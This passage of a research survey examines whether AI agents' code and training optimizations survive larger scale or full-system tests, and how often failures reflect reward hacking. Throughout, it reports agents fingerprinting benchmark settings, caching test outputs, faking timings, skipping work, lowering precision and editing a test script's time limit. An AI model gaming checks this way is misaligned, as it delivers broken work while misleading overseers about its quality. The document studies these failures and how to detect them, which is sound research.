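Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) applies a simple version of this process to training speed. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs it briefly and keeps the changes that reduce the loss. The agent found about 20 changes on a 12-layer model that also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

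The 11% saving is for a complete training run, so it measures the downstream effect directly. The two training times alone don't show how much each change contributed, or whether the changes helped the larger model less than the smaller one.

A longer experiment with image recognition had mixed results. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent developed a classifier over about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. It began with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a model that grew to 5.8 million parameters. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and a model of 22 million parameters. Three of its earlier decisions turned out to be wrong in the new setting.

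| Decision | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy | Effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blend pairs of training pictures (mixup) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Train towards less than full certainty (label smoothing) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Stop randomly skipping layers during training | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

All three are forms of regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training data. The small model did better with less regularization, while the larger model did better with more. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that the larger number of categories and the model's greater capacity explain the change. The agent carried its old settings into the new phase without comment and re-tested them only after a person told it to.

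These reversals don't isolate the effect of model size, because the data and some of the evaluation procedures also changed. Each comparison also comes from a single research run, and a difference of 0.13 points could easily be noise. The agent's decisions may well have been correct for CIFAR-10, but it was wrong to assume that they were correct in general.

The agent's progress slowed further on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Only two of its 18 ideas improved the model there, together raising accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. About a third of its ideas had succeeded on the two smaller datasets.

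### Development scores and held-out scores

A method that works on one set of questions can also fail on new ones, even at the same model size. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a hidden set of questions. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours training Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They tried to raise its average score on six development tasks: mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and acting in a simulated household.

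Each task had a held-out counterpart, unknown to the agents, that tested the same ability with different material, such as later mathematics contests. The table compares the agents' model with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which the base model's developer had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Development score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
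| Developer's model | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model gained 51.4 points on the development tasks and 39.0 on the held-out tasks, about 76% as much. The developer's model gained 50.6 and 38.7 points, which is also about 76%. The held-out tasks are harder, so a smaller gain on them is expected. Without the developer's model for comparison, the difference might have suggested that the agents had fitted their model to the development questions. Comparison with another trained model can thus show how large a gain to expect, as Amdahl's law does for running time.

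The average gap between the models combines very different results on individual tasks. In mathematics, the agents' model trailed the developer's by 5.8 points on the development questions and by 9.2 on the held-out ones. It did much better than the developer's model at household tasks, because the agents had trained it on examples of them. It also had an advantage on the two types of household task reserved for the held-out test, although these took place in the same simulated world. In an earlier measurement with shorter answers, the agents' model trailed by about four points on average when the household tasks were excluded.

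The agents also noticed that picking the highest of many scores favours lucky results. When they re-tested 23 of their best models, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases, and the average difference across all 23 was 0.4 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore report averages over several evaluations. They tested only one size of model and do not know whether the agents' training recipe would work on a larger one.

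### What the surviving gains had in common

Testing against several different benchmarks during the search seems to help gains generalize. The best evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who also had their agents optimize for a single benchmark and found that the gains did not generalize. The agents in the weak-to-strong study also searched for improvements on one set of chat data, and one of the two methods tested on new tasks failed on code. The agents in *Athanor* optimized six quite different tasks, and their average gain persisted on new questions.

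Many of the gains that held were also tested over only a small increase in scale. The August study's methods were applied to models at most 4.7 times as large, and *autoresearch* doubled the number of layers. But gains can also fail over small increases. HybridNorm broke down when the model became 2.5 times as large, and the effect of the image classifier's settings reversed when the model became about four times as large and its data changed.

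The conditions a method depends on may be a better guide to whether it will work at larger scale. The weak-to-strong method that failed on code needed a student that could already judge code fairly well, and the one that failed on Sonnet 4 needed the untrained model to have clear preferences. Researchers can sometimes check such a condition with little effort before a full training run. In the Sonnet 4 test, for example, they could have measured the strength of the model's preferences on a sample of the new data.

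A gain that disappears when researchers reuse the smaller model's settings may return once they tune the method for the larger model. Zhao, Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the same settings at both model sizes, so HybridNorm might train successfully with different ones. The two optimizer studies adjusted hyperparameters in different ways and reached different conclusions about speedups at larger sizes.

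These patterns come from a few studies that differ in their agents, tasks and models, and only the single-benchmark experiment deliberately varied one of these factors. Successes may also be overreported, since people are more likely to announce an agent's method when it works. Still, human researchers' methods failed in the same ways long before agents began proposing their own. When an agent's training method stops working at a larger scale, the settings, the baseline and the method's assumptions are plausible causes to check alongside reward hacking.

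## When a gain fails to survive, how often is reward hacking the cause?

Few studies have examined failed gains one by one to find out why each failed. In two that did, reward hacking accounted for 11 of 16 failures in one and 7 of 14 in the other. Both studies tested single programs rather than complete systems, using held-out inputs, and both figures change a lot depending on how reward hacking is defined. Two other studies used measures that count every shortfall as reward hacking, whatever its cause.

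### Gallego's kernel searches

The most detailed evidence comes from Gallego, who had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write kernels in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) has 10 tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating fluids, and a second suite has 12 tasks from cryptography.

Each task has three settings that the search measures, such as three grid sizes, and a fourth that it holds out until the end. The model starts from a working kernel and usually gets 10 to 15 rounds to improve it. After each round it sees its speed and correctness in the three measured settings. If fᵢ is the kernel's speed in setting i as a fraction of the hardware's limit, the score is

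(f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any output is wrong.

Of 65 searches, 53 ended in a win, defined as a score at least 1.05 times the starting kernel's. In the held-out setting, 37 of the 53 winning kernels were correct and still at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel. The other 16 (30%) failed at least one of these tests. A language model, Claude Fable 5, then looked for the cause of each failure. It had to cite specific code or measurements as evidence, and Gallego reviewed that evidence. The model found four causes. It also found that four of the 37 kernels that passed had done so by recognizing the held-out setting.

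| Cause | Wins | Example | Speedup, measured settings | Speedup, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only in the measured settings | 9 failed | Opus, multiplying polynomials | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong in unmeasured settings | 2 failed | Gemini, table lookups | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| Strategy suited only to the measured data | 3 failed | Gemini, sorting points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
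| No room to improve | 2 failed | Gemini, number-theoretic transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |
| Recognized the held-out setting | 4 passed | GPT-5.5, Kyber encryption | 3.92× | 4.08× |

### Why the wins failed

Most of the nine kernels that were fast only in the measured settings used fingerprinting. In the polynomial task, the number of polynomials was 2 in every measured setting and 3 in the held-out one. Opus wrote fast code for 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for everything else. The output for 3 was correct, but the kernel ran at 0.90 times the starting kernel's speed. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform ran at 2.95 times the original speed at the measured sizes, but at the held-out size it fell back on a much slower method and ran at 0.23 times the original speed.

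One of the nine contains no branch that checks the setting. Opus rewrote a multiplication routine so that each GPU thread keeps a small table. In the measured settings, each thread contains three copies of the routine, and the kernel ran at 2.10 times its original speed. In the held-out setting, each thread contains 15 copies, which no longer fit in the GPU's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out setting in ten rounds of written reasoning.

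The two kernels with wrong output failed in different ways. For the lookup task, Gemini wrote a complete second branch for another number system but got one constant slightly wrong, and no test ran that branch during the search. GPT-5.5 wrote the same branch with the right constant, and its kernel was 27.2 times as fast in the held-out setting. For a statistics kernel, Opus wrote special versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other size to the 32-dimension version, including the held-out problem, which had 24 dimensions.

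Code can also overfit without a special branch. In the bucket task, the measured data spread points evenly over the buckets, and Gemini gave each bucket to a single worker. The held-out data put about 38% of the points into one bucket, so one worker had to do most of the waiting work alone. In a simulation of magnetism, Opus's kernel scored 1.13 overall, although it ran at only 0.96 times the starting kernel's speed on two of the three measured grids. Its speedup on the smallest grid, about 1.57 times (1.13³ / 0.96²), outweighed both slowdowns. The held-out grid was closer in size to the two larger grids, and the kernel ran at 0.94 times the original speed on it.

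The four winners that passed by recognizing the held-out setting came from the tasks whose descriptions revealed it. The description for Kyber, an encryption method, listed two possible values for a parameter, one of which was the held-out value. GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each. When Gallego later removed such hints and repeated the searches, the code branches that depended on them disappeared.

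### How well the held-out test detected gaming

Suppose we count a kernel as gaming if it was fast only in the measured settings, gave wrong output elsewhere, or detected the held-out setting. The 53 wins then divide as follows.

| | Flagged by the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Not gaming | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 16 | 37 | 53 |

The test flagged 16 kernels. Of these, 11 were among the 15 gaming kernels, for a recall of 73% and a precision of 69%. The remaining 5 were among the 38 other kernels, a false positive rate of 13%.

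Precision depends on how common gaming is. Suppose only 5% of wins involved gaming and the test worked equally well. Out of 1,000 wins, it would flag about 37 of the 50 gaming kernels and about 125 of the other 950, so only 23% of its flags would be right.

Precision depends even more on what counts as gaming. If the three overfitted kernels also count, it rises to 14 of 16, or 88%. If only wrong output counts, it drops to 2 of 16, or 13%. Gemini's wrong constant could easily be an ordinary bug in untested code, which would leave 10 correct flags in the original count.

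There may have been more than four misses, because Gallego graded the 16 failures and five of the kernels that passed, but not the other 32. A kernel could also lose most of its speedup and still pass. A second kernel for the bucket task passed despite being 8.36 times as fast on the measured data and only 1.18 times as fast on the held-out data.

### How reliable the grades are

A second language model graded the same 21 kernels without seeing the first set of grades. It chose the same category for 15 of them and agreed on whether the kernel was gamed or benign for 18. Two of the disagreements were over kernels that favour the measured setting without adding a branch that checks for it, including Opus's multiplication routine. Two others were over small slowdowns that could be either overfitting or noise.

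Noise could explain the smaller shortfalls. In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego reports that held-out speeds shifted by tens of percentage points between sessions as the chip's temperature and the contents of its caches changed. The published results therefore compare each kernel with the starting kernel in the same session, but even these ratios look noisy. Two kernels for simulating heat had gained nothing in the search, yet they ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times the starting kernel's speed on the held-out size. Ratios such as 0.94 and 0.97 are therefore weak evidence of overfitting, though 0.23 and 0.34 are hard to explain by noise.

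All the results come from one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, with one search for each combination of model and task. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. In the polynomial task, the new winner reached almost the same held-out speed as before (0.89 times the original) but favoured the measured settings in a different way. In the multiplication task, none of the ten new kernels beat the starting kernel, so there was no gain to test. The experiment shows that ordinary search can produce gaming, but the 30% failure rate could easily differ with other chips, models or tasks. The experiment timed kernels alone, so the rate does not apply to gains that fail in a complete program.

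### Disagreement about what counts

Researchers disagree about whether some common techniques are reward hacking. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats code written for one input size as a normal GPU optimization, so its test keeps the sizes fixed and changes only the values, multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. One GPT-5.5 kernel failed this test. It was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but at the benchmark's input size it returned its input unchanged. The original benchmark used no negative inputs, so the output was correct and the kernel scored a 374x speedup.

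On this view, many of Gallego's nine correct but specialized kernels would be legitimate in a program that only uses the measured sizes. But he asked for code that works with any setting. A programmer who wants one kernel for many sizes has reason to reject code that slows down on most of them, even if someone else could use it.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected the baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster with slightly less precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting, but the original benchmark left it off. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times. The baseline correction alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the new inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. A weak baseline was the only cause in 60% of the affected problems. Some failures on the new inputs were also unintentional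 numerical errors.

Reward hacking was rare among the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Two language models reviewed every kernel, and manual review confirmed four of the six that both flagged, or 0.9% of the total. Requiring both models to flag a kernel may have excluded some real hacks.

### Counting every gap as reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) defines reward hacking much more broadly. It classified 73.8% of kernel optimizations as hacks because they did not speed up a full training run. It lists specializing for a few input sizes and changing precision settings as examples of exploits, but it applies the label regardless of why an optimization failed to speed up the run.

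The study used three models and let each search run for 100 steps. The kernel tasks came from the benchmark KernelBench. The gap between the share of these tasks with a local gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at 10 steps to 57.8 at 100. The study also covered ALE-Bench, where agents write programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. On that benchmark, 46.8% of optimizations improved the score on a small set of test cases but not on the full set.

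The rule would have misclassified several of Gallego's kernels. The number-theoretic transform was a real improvement that ran into a hardware limit. It scored 1.01, but a slightly different measurement could have given 0.99, and the rule would then have classified it as a hack. The rule would have counted the Kyber kernel as a real gain.

The increase with more steps could also have causes other than reward hacking. A longer search finds more local gains, including real ones too small to show in a full training run. It also has more chances to pick a kernel that measured faster only by chance. If timings have a standard deviation of 2% and an agent tries kernels that are all as fast as the original, the best of 10 will look about 3.1% faster on average, and the best of 100 about 5.0%. The study counted any speedup above 1.0 times as a local gain, so chance differences like these would qualify.

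For ALE-Bench, a small set of test cases creates a similar problem. When many programs are compared, the one that scores best on those cases is likely to fit them unusually well, even if no program recognizes a particular case. This is ordinary overfitting, and whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the definition.

The 46.8%, like the 73.8% for kernels, therefore measures how often gains failed to survive. Applying Gallego's 69% to either figure would not give a rate of reward hacking, because the failures he studied came from a different kind of test.

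### Features that work alone but fail together

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure a similar gap in larger programs. Agents wrote 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests combined those features. The reward hacking gap is

visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

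The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into code a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

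A database program with a gap of 65 points had a different problem. Its commands for joining, grouping and filtering data each worked alone, so it passed every visible test. But the commands did not share information, so a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. When they sorted the agents' programs by type of failure, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. Their gap formula, however, counts both as reward hacking.

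Independent bugs can create a gap without any reward hacking. If each feature works in 97% of situations, tests of single features pass 97% of the time, while hidden tests that combine five features pass about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The pass rate is 11 points lower on the hidden tests because each one has more ways to fail.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a large C compiler that Claude had written with human guidance. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting programs that contain errors, such as a variable defined twice. The compiler's developers had used a different test suite, which contained only valid programs. The gap matters to users who need reliable error messages, but it is poor evidence of reward hacking because it reflects a kind of test that was missing during development.

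Each SpecBench task comes with a reference program that passes every test in both suites, so an agent's failures cannot be due to impossible tests. But because the reference program is complete, it does not show how large a gap between the suites to expect from an honest but unfinished attempt. The real compiler that the agent wrote had a 10-point gap, which may be closer to what honest work produces.

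### Reviewing failures by hand

*Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that ordinary errors, as well as reward hacks, can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so it uses an AI monitor to confirm which solutions exploited the tests. *EvilGenie* gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, and its researchers manually reviewed the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test.

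Seven of the 14 were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs but do not solve the whole problem. The other four were genuine attempts that failed, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case.

Five of the seven hacks came from nine faulty problems, whose tests contained errors or accepted only one of several valid answers. On some of these, an agent could hardly pass without copying the expected answers. On the other 145 problems, 2 of the 9 flagged solutions were hacks. These samples are very small, but they suggest that faulty tests can increase both the amount of reward hacking and the share of failures it explains.

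### Whether intent matters

Defining reward hacking by what an agent intended can give a different answer from defining it by what the agent's code does. Opus's multiplication routine harmed performance outside the measured settings, but nothing in Opus's written reasoning suggests that it meant to favour those settings. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini edited the test script and removed its time limit, apparently because it thought the script was broken. *EvilGenie* counted this as reward hacking even though the program Gemini submitted was correct and passed the original tests.

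The agent's intent makes little difference to someone deciding whether to install its code. A kernel that is slow at most sizes is a bad general-purpose kernel whether the agent made it that way by mistake or on purpose. Intent matters more for deciding how far to trust the agent's other work. An agent that knowingly stores test answers may look for similar shortcuts elsewhere, whereas one that makes an honest mistake may only need better tests.

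Written reasoning gives some evidence of intent, but it can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 explained one special branch by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The comment shows that it knew what it was optimizing for, but not that it thought doing so was forbidden. Separate records of what the code does, what the instructions allowed and what the agent appears to have known are therefore more informative than a single label.

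### How to sort a failed gain

Suppose the photo company's new resizing function is twice as fast in its microbenchmark. Resizing takes 5% of the running time, so each 100-second batch should take 2.5 seconds less, but the company measures a saving of only 0.2 seconds. It can look for the cause in five steps, starting with the simpler explanations.

1. **Time it again.** The company should alternate the old and new versions in the same session, with the same settings, and repeat the microbenchmark too. If the 2.5-second saving appears, the first measurement was wrong. If the microbenchmark gain disappears, there was never a local gain to lose.

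2. **Run a known-good control.** This is a change whose benefit the company has already confirmed, such as an earlier upgrade that reliably saves 3 seconds per batch. If the test cannot detect that saving either, the test is at fault. The control should affect a similar part of the program, because a test may detect faster compression and still miss faster resizing.

3. **Recalculate the Amdahl prediction.** The company should measure the function's share and speedup inside the running program, using real uploads. If the function is only 1.04 times as fast there, the predicted saving is 5 × (1 − 1/1.04), or about 0.2 seconds, which matches the result. The remaining question is why the microbenchmark showed a larger speedup. Unrealistic pictures and a warm cache could explain it, and so could code that recognizes the test.

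4. **Look for a saturated resource.** If the function really is twice as fast on real uploads, the program may be waiting for something else, such as the disk. The company can run a batch with all its files in memory. If the saving then appears, the disk was hiding a real improvement.

5. **Read the code and the transcript.** Reviewers should look for stored answers, skipped work, and branches that match the benchmark's settings. They should also run the code on inputs that would use its untested branches, because a wrong constant or a routine that uses too much storage is easy to miss by reading. Removing a suspicious branch and timing the function again shows how much of the gain depended on it.

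The code may still be a reward hack even if the shortfall has another explanation. A function that returns a stored picture instead of computing a new one would also save no time while the program waits for the disk. The company should therefore read the code if the local gain is implausibly large or the output looks wrong. If all five steps don't explain the shortfall, it should record the cause as unknown, not as reward hacking.

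## Which reward hacks pass a full-system check?

Code that skips required work really does save time, so a full-system check that measures only time will credit it.

Suppose an agent speeds up the photo company's resizing by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest, instead of averaging neighbouring pixels. The function now takes a tenth of the time. Amdahl's law predicts a saving of 5 × (1 − 1/10), or 4.5 seconds per batch, and the company measures the same saving, so the survival ratio is 1. The pictures now have jagged edges, but a check that only measures time doesn't detect this. To catch such hacks, the check must also cover output quality, memory use, reliability and anything else the work was meant to provide.

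### False times and skipped work

Some reward hacks falsify the measured time, while others really save time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, reports that its checks flagged 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 shortened the reported time by replacing functions that the timer relied on. Another 100 moved work to a GPU queue that the timer did not cover, and 67 stored the correct output during the correctness check and returned it during timing.

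The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to lower the numerical precision. For example, a kernel might calculate with 16-bit numbers and then convert the results to the 32-bit format the task required. This does save time, but it makes the results less accurate.

A full-system check is good at catching false timings. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) installs AI-written kernels in the software that runs AI models and times whole requests from a separate program that the kernels cannot modify, so the measured time includes work in any GPU queue. Kernels that reuse stored outputs should also fail, because the model's internal data keep changing and old results would soon corrupt its answers. Huang and colleagues argue that their accuracy test also catches lower precision, but it can only do so if the loss of accuracy is large enough to measure.

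### The two softmax kernels

Agarwal and colleagues found two kernels that skipped work and still passed a standard correctness test. Both were for softmax, which turns a row of numbers x₁, x₂, … into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of xᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

Each row in the benchmark had 393,216 numbers, so the average share was about 0.0000025. The test allowed an error of 0.01, about 4,000 times as large, and would have accepted an output of all zeros. Three of the other 59 tasks had the same weakness.

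One kernel split each row into 384 blocks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each block separately. Every block added up to 1, so the row added up to 384 instead of 1. The typical value was 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, well within the permitted error. This kernel scored 1.741×, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible for an operation that has to move so much data.

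Agarwal and colleagues did not install either kernel in a complete model, but Amdahl's law gives the likely effect on running time. If softmax took 5% of the model's running time, the first kernel would save 2.1% of the total and the second almost 5%. Both would have survival ratios near 1, and the second, which did less of the work, would look better. Measuring memory use or counting crashes would probably not expose either kernel.

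A test of the model's answers would be more likely to catch the fault, depending on how the model uses the shares. Suppose a language model uses the first kernel to choose its next word from four words, split into two blocks of two. The exponentials are 8 and 8 in one block, and 2 and 0.1 in the other. The correct share for the third word is 2/18.1, or 11%. Applying softmax to each block separately gives that word 2/2.1, or 95%, and the first two words 50% each, so the model wrongly picks the third word. If the blocks had similar totals, the ranking would hardly change, and a test that checked only the chosen word could miss the fault.

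Agarwal and colleagues propose three more direct checks: measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties, such as whether each softmax row adds up to 1. Checking how much the kernel wrote would not have caught the first kernel, which filled its whole output, although they state that any one of the three checks would catch both kernels.

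### Hacks in real software projects

*GSO* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to speed up code from real software projects. An agent succeeds if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes HackDetector, an additional check for the benchmark. GPT-5 receives the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria, and judges several times whether the agent's patch is a hack. HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

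HackDetector classified an average of 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught many of them, but hacks that passed those tests made up 18% of attempts on average and up to 30% for some models, such as OpenAI's o3. Only 1–5% of attempts were hacks that also met the speed requirement. These percentages depend on GPT-5's judgment. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged hacks by hand, but they give no error rate.

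They also describe four hacks in detail. The table considers what would happen if a company installed each one.

| Patch | Likely result in production |
|---|---|
| o3 made Python load a different copy of NumPy, a numerical library, instead of the copy it had to improve | The gain vanishes, because the project's own code is no faster |
| GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of answers for all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers | Programs that use 16-bit numbers may speed up, but some other uses of the function may break |
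| Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked only three row numbers in a list to decide whether the rows were consecutive | The gain is real, but the program sometimes returns the wrong rows |
| A Gemini model deleted a step that registers new data types in Pydantic, a library for checking data | The gain is real, but programs crash when they try to save certain objects |

A full-system timing test would probably catch the o3 patch, but it could easily pass the Claude and Gemini patches if its workload left out the cases where they fail. GPT-5's table is harder to classify. It gives correct answers for the numbers it covers, so some programmers might accept it as a crude optimization. But it takes up 128 KB, too much for a 32 KB cache, so its speed advantage could shrink in a large program.

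An optimization that stores results can also pass a full-system test if the test repeats the same work. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 100 optimization tasks from a benchmark that timed each workload many times within one process. The agent matched the human expert on 62 tasks, but a detector based partly on GSO's flagged 18 of these successes as hacks. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or kept other data between runs.

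Deng and colleagues then repeated the experiment, timing only the first run. The agent matched the expert on 49 tasks, using hacks on three of them. The number of successes the detector accepted rose only from 44 to 46, so the repeated runs had mostly added false gains. The photo company would have the same problem if it timed one batch ten times in a single process, because every picture would already be in storage after the first pass.

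### Four reasons for a miss

A reward hack that saves real time can pass for four main reasons.

| Reason | Example in the photo program | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured cost | Resizing needs four times as much memory | Measure memory and everything else users depend on |
| Rare input | Very wide panoramas come out cropped | Test unusual inputs deliberately |
| Delayed harm | The files open normally, but the print shop's software rejects them a week later | Run the later steps as well |
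| Effect too small to see | Colours are slightly duller | Test more pictures and compare them with the original program's output |

One hack can belong to several rows. For example, lowering precision can reduce accuracy, which a test that covers only time won't measure. Even a test that covers accuracy may miss the loss if it is too small to detect or appears only in long answers.

### Unmeasured costs

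Zhang and colleagues measured the peak GPU memory use of AI-written kernels and found that 28% of the correct kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, needed more memory than PyTorch. Using more memory to save time is a normal optimization, so these kernels are not necessarily hacks. But a kernel that is twice as fast and needs three times the memory can crash a server that handles large batches. A timing test on a lightly loaded machine would miss this.

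Tests of small parts can also overstate memory savings. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single-operation tasks, but on only 36% of the complete-model tasks.

Sometimes a full-system check doesn't measure whether the work achieved its purpose. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wanted agents to train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments, but some agents instead found patterns in the datasets that revealed the right labels. On math problems, the most common answer was often correct. In coding, agents grouped the solutions by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were more reliable.

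The predictions were more accurate, but they didn't depend on the weak model or on what the strong model already knew, so they didn't help answer the research question. The methods also worked on held-out test problems, including harder coding questions, because the same patterns appeared there. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend searching on several subjects and then testing on new datasets. They used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

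Agents also exploited lucky random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next model and repeated this. Part of such a gain should disappear on new data. Limiting submissions stopped the agents' hacks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

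### Rare inputs

A patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why random tests can miss a serious fault. The patch was for Hugging Face's Datasets, a library for handling training data. Datasets can copy consecutive rows about 100 times as fast as scattered ones, so it first has to check whether the requested rows are consecutive. The expert's patch checked the whole list of row numbers, while Claude's checked only the first, middle and last. Given the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, Claude's patch treated the rows as consecutive and returned row 3 instead of row 7.

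If a test shuffles 1,000 rows at random, the chance that those three numbers all land in the expected places is about one in a billion. But if a user requests 1,000 consecutive rows with one replaced, the patch detects the replacement only if it is at one of the three positions it checks, so it returns a wrong row 99.7% of the time. Random lists are therefore a poor substitute for the slightly edited lists that people might use.

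Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests caught a similar fault in the kernel that was meant to replace negative numbers with zero. For inputs of one size, it returned them unchanged. Negative numbers are common in real models, so a test of output quality would probably expose the fault. A full-system test with only positive data would miss it, and the entire time saving would appear in the results. With inputs of any other size, the kernel ran correct code, so the outputs would be right but the 374× speedup would disappear.

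These hidden tests had the largest effect on single operations, where they reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x. On chains of operations, they reduced the average speedup by only about 3% after the baseline was corrected. They also missed the four hacks that manual review later confirmed.

In one of these, a Gemini model replaced a calculation of the output's length with a constant. The program sorts its data into 32 groups, and the constant is correct only if none of them is empty. No group was empty in the random tests. Real data could produce an empty group, and even a full-system test might not include such data.

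Another of the four is a less convincing example of a hack. GPT-5.5's kernel computed the running product of a long row of numbers and stopped once the product reached zero. In the tests, this happened within about the first 150 of 32,768 numbers. Zero times any ordinary number is zero, so the output is wrong only if an infinite or invalid value comes later in the row. If the product never reaches zero, the output is still right, but the kernel can't save time by stopping early. A full-system test on such data would show a smaller gain.

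### Delayed harm

Small errors can build up after a kernel has passed its own tests. Huang and colleagues describe an AI-written kernel that added partial results in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. Both changes slightly altered the results because computers store a limited number of digits. The kernel passed every unit test, but the errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps of text generation, and the model became less accurate on mathematics problems. This may well have been an honest mistake, but a deliberate cut in precision could have a similar effect.

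The length of the test matters here. Suppose a faulty kernel changes one token in every 10,000. An answer of 20 tokens has only a 0.2% chance of containing a change, but an answer of 1,000 tokens has a chance of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Some changes would be harmless, but others could make a long calculation go wrong. A check that used only short answers could therefore pass a kernel that harms longer answers.

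Across the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, an average of only 47.65% of the kernels that passed all their unit tests also preserved the larger model's accuracy. This figure may overstate the harm, because a kernel failed if accuracy declined. Unless the rule allowed for random variation, a harmless kernel could fail almost half the time. Each model's percentage also comes from few kernels, because the benchmark has only 31 tasks.

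The harm from a reward hack can also stay hidden until a model begins to learn. One of the four kernels that passed Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests calculates a training loss, but it compared predictions with the wrong answers. Because the test predictions were random, the average loss was nearly the same as with the right answers, and the kernel scored 8.3×. A new model's predictions are also close to random, so this kernel might pass a brief training test. In a longer run, it should become clear that the loss no longer reflects how well the model is doing.

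### Effects too small to see

The last of the four kernels, written by Claude Sonnet, was for a network that processes a sequence step by step. Claude's version started the network with zeros instead of the random values used in the original program. After 512 steps, this changed the output by less than the permitted error of 0.001. The change reduced the running time by only about 2% and may be harmless for sequences of that length, but the starting values would matter more for shorter ones.

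Tests of answer quality have a similar limit. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points, so a real loss of 0.3 points would be hard to detect. An agent that made 20 changes, each losing 0.3 points, could lower accuracy by 6 points even if each one passed a comparison with the previous version. Comparing the latest version with the original would make the accumulated loss much easier to detect.

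A drop in quality can be hard to recognize in production even when users notice it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults. These bugs were not reward hacks, but a hack that occasionally made answers worse could be just as hard to notice.

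## Can an agent learn to pass the check without improving the system?

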